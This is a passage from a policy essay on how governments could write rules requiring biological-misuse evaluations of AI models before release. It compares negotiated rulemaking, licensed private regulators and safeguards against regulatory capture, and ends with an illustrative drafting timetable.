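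An advisory committee can start earlier. American law requires these committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view, but whether a committee is balanced depends on the question it is considering. A committee split evenly between frontier developers and university laboratories, for example, might unanimously oppose a rule that delays the release of models. Officials can also ignore the advice, as they did after a federal board recommended compulsory DNA screening standards in 2006. Requiring officials to answer each recommendation in writing would at least make them explain their reasons.

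Having independent chairs draft the rules prevents companies from writing them. The main complaints in Brussels were about unequal access to the chairs and missing meeting minutes. A government could fix both problems and still have independent chairs do the drafting.

### Negotiated rulemaking

Of these procedures, negotiated rulemaking gives companies the largest formal part in writing government rules. In the United States, an agency sets up a committee in which its staff negotiate a text with companies, campaign groups and other affected parties. If the committee agrees on a text, the agency normally publishes it as its proposed rule and invites comments as usual. Agreement must be unanimous unless the members unanimously accept a lower standard, so each member starts with a veto over the committee's text.

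Philip Harter argued for this procedure in 1982, in work for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate. Companies and campaigners were treating rule-making as preparation for a lawsuit. Harter thought they would deal with their real concerns if they bargained face to face. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, quote his claim that a rule supported by all the interests would have "a political legitimacy" that other rules arguably lack. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990, largely because supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

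In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises. Agencies completed 35 negotiated rules from 1983 to 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of all final rules. These took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the talks to the final rule. A rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River took 179 days, while one on protecting farmworkers from pesticides took nearly seven years, and one party left those talks. Agencies had abandoned 13 of the 67 negotiations they had announced by the end of 1996, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998).

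An earlier study had found that negotiation saved the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 11 months per rule, but it covered only four negotiated rules. Coglianese looked at all of the agency's negotiated rules:

| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Four negotiated rules in the earlier study | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| Those 12 plus three unfinished ones, counted as if they had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 | 1,104 |
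| The agency's more substantial rules in general | 1,108 | 872 |

The 95-day time saving for the 12 completed rules may not be real. Coglianese counted from the public notice of the talks, while the earlier study counted from internal files that could start about four months sooner. The negotiations also took more of the participants' time than an ordinary rule would have.

Coglianese reports that six of the 12 negotiated rules led to lawsuits. The usual rate was about 35% for rules under two major environmental laws and about a quarter for all EPA rules. But with only 12 rules, six or more would lead to lawsuits by chance about one time in five even if negotiation had no effect and the true rate were 35%. The figures are therefore decent evidence that negotiation did not greatly reduce lawsuits, though they only weakly support the idea that it increased them.

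Some of the lawsuits came from groups that had no seat on the negotiating committee. The EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner gasoline with the oil, car and renewable fuel industries and with environmental groups, and one news report called the agreement "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule, oil companies sued over the agency's plan to publish data about individual refiners. An association of tank-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, then sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried. Venezuela and Brazil later won a trade case over the treatment of foreign refiners. A rule on biological models could fail in the same way if developers and safety groups negotiated it without universities and agreed to make universities responsible for what others did with the universities' models.

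Harter replied in the same journal. He objected to how Coglianese measured the time rules took, and pointed out that one negotiated rule was delayed because Congress was rewriting the law behind it. Coglianese accepted the example but said that new laws delay ordinary rules too. Harter also said that Coglianese had overlooked differences between lawsuits. He had a point, since one oil company sued over an inconsistency in the gasoline rule, and the agency then admitted the inconsistency and corrected it.

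Harter's most important argument was that negotiation produces better rules, which would matter more than a few months' delay. Freeman and Langbein partly support this, concluding from a study of EPA negotiations that the procedure generates more information, helps participants learn more, builds more trust and produces rules that participants find more acceptable. Officials who know less than the companies would value the information. But participants can all be happy with a rule that leaves people who weren't involved in the negotiation at risk.

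Critics also worry about regulatory capture. In 1996 Judge Richard Posner considered an education official's promise to follow whatever student-loan companies and others agreed, unless there were compelling reasons not to. He said it sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated", and his court held that the promise was not binding. The legal scholar William Funk described a wood-stove rule in which the EPA presented bargained decisions as the result of its own scientific reasoning. Schuck and Kochevar reply that public comments and the courts would catch a really bad bargain. This safeguard would be weaker for biological tests, because outsiders without access to the data could not tell whether a threshold was based on evidence or bargaining.

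Full agreement does not guarantee speed either. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Negotiated Rulemaking Draft Report* (2017) classes a Coast Guard rule on oil spills as a full consensus and an EPA rule on asbestos in schools as a partial one. By Coglianese's count, the Coast Guard rule took 1,516 days and the EPA rule took 290.

Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best when officials can easily identify the parties and expect them to make concessions. Those conditions could hold for DNA sellers agreeing on a common format for reporting suspicious orders, but they do not hold for the makers of more than a thousand biological models. A committee of 25 also cannot represent everyone a pandemic would threaten.

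### Private regulators licensed by the state

Gillian Hadfield, an economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose a regulator, but could switch. They expect competition to produce cheaper oversight and new technology for checking compliance. Ball points out that a scheme of this kind would cover Clark's own company.

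One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. If a regulator found that a client's model gave dangerous help with a virus and required three months of extra safeguards, the client could switch to a regulator that required less.

In the voluntary version of his proposal, Ball uses a shared penalty to discourage companies from choosing lax regulators. If companies A and B both choose a lax regulator and B's model causes serious harm, the government can withdraw the regulator's licence, and both companies then lose their protection from lawsuits. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator that tolerates carelessness in others. Ball would also have the government audit the regulators periodically, and he suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares they hold in AI companies or limiting how many staff come from the industry.

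He calls withdrawing a regulator's licence "a blunt instrument", and it might be too blunt to use. If most of the industry relied on one regulator, the penalty would punish many careful companies at once, so officials would hesitate to impose it. It would also do little to remedy a pandemic that had already happened, so the periodic audits would have to identify a weak regulator before then.

A 2026 proposal in the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* more directly addresses companies shopping for auditors. Frontier developers would have to fund audits and red-teaming by licensed firms, but they could not choose their auditor or pay it directly. The government would define the safety outcomes, and federal bodies would provide technical standards. Auditors would be well paid and would face limits on later work for companies they had audited.

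I think having the government assign auditors would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark were counting on. Someone in government would need the expertise to assign the auditors and judge their work.

The Belfer Center prefers licensed firms to direct regulation partly because agencies struggle to hire scarce specialists, but it acknowledges that developers and auditors need them too. Guaranteed demand might attract investment in training more specialists, though probably not quickly.

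California considered private certifiers in an early version of SB 813 and then dropped them. Licensing mainly determines who checks compliance, so a government that licensed auditors would still need one of the other procedures to decide, in public, what the audits must show.

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

**Published submissions and meeting records** let outsiders trace a change in the draft rules to the person who asked for it. The records should cover private calls as well as formal meetings. Drafters should also publish their answer to each requested change. This would make it harder to present a bargain as science, which Funk says happened with the rules for wood stoves.

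Conflict-of-interest rules keep people from drafting a text that affects their own income. Members, and any consultants who summarise submissions, should declare their jobs, shares, grants and free access to models. Letting people with such ties give evidence but not draft would be more practical than banning them all, which would exclude too many biosecurity specialists.

**Paid places for public-interest groups** stop the discussion from being only between officials and companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a version of this called tripartism. They argued that when officials and companies deal with each other for years, they learn to cooperate, which is often useful, but companies can also capture the regulator more easily. They would therefore give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations,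 and the same right to take a company to court. They would also let other groups compete for that place, since the group holding it could itself become too friendly with the company.

Payment matters because taking part is expensive. Schuck and Kochevar cite a finding that participants in negotiated rulemaking spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in ordinary rulemaking. The money should come from the government, and officials should check who else funds each group, because two groups that depended on the same funder, such as Sentinel Bio, would not be fully independent of each other. At least one paid member also needs access to the confidential test results, to check what developers say about them.

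**Separate seats for small firms and academic laboratories** prevent large developers from speaking for everyone who makes a model. They also bring in technical knowledge that a developer alone does not have. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* observes that an AI developer knows what its model can do, a researcher knows the project's purpose, and a laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them has all the relevant information.

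Officials may not know which affected groups they have left out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, the Administrative Conference advised agencies to use "conveners" to identify the affected interests before talks begin. American law also lets people apply to join the committee if they think none of its proposed members represents them. The case of the tank-truck companies shows why both steps are useful.

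**A government draft that takes effect if talks fail** stops a company that prefers no rule from getting its way by stalling. The best example in Coglianese's article is a power station whose pollution obscured the view of the Grand Canyon. The EPA first proposed a 70% cut in sulphur emissions, averaged over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. Since the proposal satisfied neither side, both had a reason to negotiate, and within two months they agreed on 90%, averaged over a year.

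This is only one case, and irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity still sued. But it suggests that the draft should be neither so strict nor so lenient that one side prefers it to every likely agreement, because that side would then stall.

**A review date** keeps an early mistake from becoming permanent. Benjamin Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2026), in *Governing the AI–biotech convergence*, point out that officials know too little about a new technology at first, and by the time they know more, it is too widely used to change easily. They recommend regular reviews and rules made of separate parts, so that officials can replace one without reopening the rest. For example, officials could change a biological test while keeping the duty to test. The old test should remain in force until a new one replaces it, or companies would gain by delaying the review.

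### Competition law

Developers that agree among themselves to delay launches for safety tests risk breaking competition law, and they can do so without meaning to in a meeting run by officials. Suppose an official asks three developers how long they could hold back their next models for tests, and each says six weeks. Each now knows its rivals' plans, and a court might later ask whether they had agreed to delay.

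Ball warns that developers could break antitrust law even by sharing safety research directly with each other, and he wants a government or private body to act as an intermediary. Officials could ask each developer separately, in writing, about delays and costs, and share only the range of answers. In joint meetings, officials would keep the discussion to an agenda of test methods and safeguards, with a competition lawyer present.

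The final decision should also belong to the state. American courts generally grant antitrust immunity to companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition, but they don't give private agreements among companies the same protection. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused this immunity to a maker of steel conduit that had packed a private standards body's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Other countries have different rules, so a government should get written advice from its own competition authority before the first meeting.

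Competition law also limits what officials can publish. Detailed minutes help outsiders detect regulatory capture, but they would also help rivals coordinate if they revealed launch plans. Officials can remove dates and prices and still publish what each company asked for.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Evidence on biological misuse could help an attacker if it includes, for example, the questions that got past a model's filter or the steps a model suggested for altering a virus. If test questions are public, developers could also train their models on them, which would make the results meaningless.

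The government can publish what developers must do and keep the dangerous details in a confidential annex. The public text might require developers to test whether their models help users make a virus more transmissible, and specify the test result that triggers stronger safeguards. The annex would contain the test questions and the marking scheme. Outsiders could then debate the threshold without seeing the questions.

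Companies should not decide what is too dangerous to publish, since they could use that reason to hide an embarrassing result. A government scientist and an outside virologist could review each request to withhold information, treating danger and commercial secrecy as separate grounds. After the oil companies sued over the gasoline rule, the EPA agreed to release only part of the refiners' data and to apply its ordinary standards to confidentiality claims. Such disputes are easier to settle before companies hand over any data.

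For each withheld document, officials can still publish who sent it, what it concerns, who read it, and whether it changed the draft rules. At least one of the people who read these documents should come from outside both government and industry. Security clearance can take months, so officials would have to start the process before they need that person's advice.

### An illustration: a rule on biological evaluation before release

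The design below is an untested illustration for an imagined mid-sized country that has several university laboratories and biotechnology firms but no frontier AI developer. Parliament has given the technology minister the power to require safety tests. The minister now wants a rule on which AI models need a biological evaluation before release, who carries it out, and what happens to the results.

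Five independent experts write the text: an AI evaluator, a virologist, a public health specialist, a statistician and a lawyer. None may have a financial interest in a company the rule would cover. They consult a 16-member group that gives advice but does not vote.

| Members | Seats | What they can tell the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | What their tests found, and how people try to misuse their models |
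| Companies that make biological models, at least one of them small | 2 | What tests would cost, and which data matters |
| University and non-profit laboratories | 3 | How the rule would affect open publication |
| A DNA seller and a drug company | 2 | What later checks can catch, and which useful functions a rule might remove |
| Independent testers and biosecurity specialists | 3 | Whether the tests measure real danger |
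| Paid public-interest groups | 3 | Which risks and costs the others have overlooked |

The process takes a year, followed by six months of preparation before the rule takes effect.

| Months | What happens | Who decides | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Officials collect written evidence on whether the country needs a rule, and a convener looks for missing interests | The minister decides whether to go ahead, and appoints the drafters and members | The evidence, the decision and everyone's financial interests |
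| 3–4 | Developers submit test results, and the drafters prepare a fallback rule | The minister approves the fallback | The fallback, the reasons for it and a list of withheld documents |
| 5–8 | The drafters meet the group every month and write two drafts | The drafters choose the wording | Both drafts, minutes within two weeks and answers to requested changes |
| 9–10 | Anyone can comment, and the drafters revise the text | The drafters | The comments and the revised text |
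| 11–12 | The minister considers the text and sets the acceptable level of risk | The minister, though parliament can reject the rule | The final rule and the reasons for any late change |
| 13–18 | Testers try the procedure on a few models | The regulator corrects the confidential annex | A summary of the problems they found |
| 36 | An independent reviewer examines the first 18 months | The minister keeps or revises the rule | The review and the minister's reply |

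The fallback rule could bar anyone from releasing a model with a listed capability of concern until an approved outside tester has examined it with its filters off and the regulator has had 30 days to read the results. If companies withhold their evidence or the drafters have no workable text by the end of month 8, the fallback goes out for public comment instead and takes effect on the same date.

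A frontier developer might skip a market of this size if it had to repeat all its tests there, so the rule should accept an evaluation done for the EU or Britain, provided the regulator can see the full results. The government could pay for university laboratories' tests.

The evidence supports some of these choices fairly well. Coglianese's figures give little reason to insist on unanimity, and the gasoline lawsuits show the danger of leaving out affected groups. The complaints in Brussels support prompt minutes and equal access to the drafters. The chemical industry's record of self-assessment supports using outside testers. The evidence for the fallback is weaker because it comes mainly from the Grand Canyon case. The evidence on paid seats shows that participation is expensive, but not that payment leads to better rules.

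The other choices are matters of judgement, including the number of drafters, the division of seats and the date of the review. The decision to take only written evidence on whether to have a rule at all is also a judgement. It limits companies' influence over the agenda but could deprive officials of useful early discussion. The timetable is ambitious. The EU's drafters needed about ten months and missed their legal deadline, and the EPA's completed negotiated rules took nearly three years on average. If the work falls behind, the drafters could write one draft instead of two, but they should keep the full two months for public comments.
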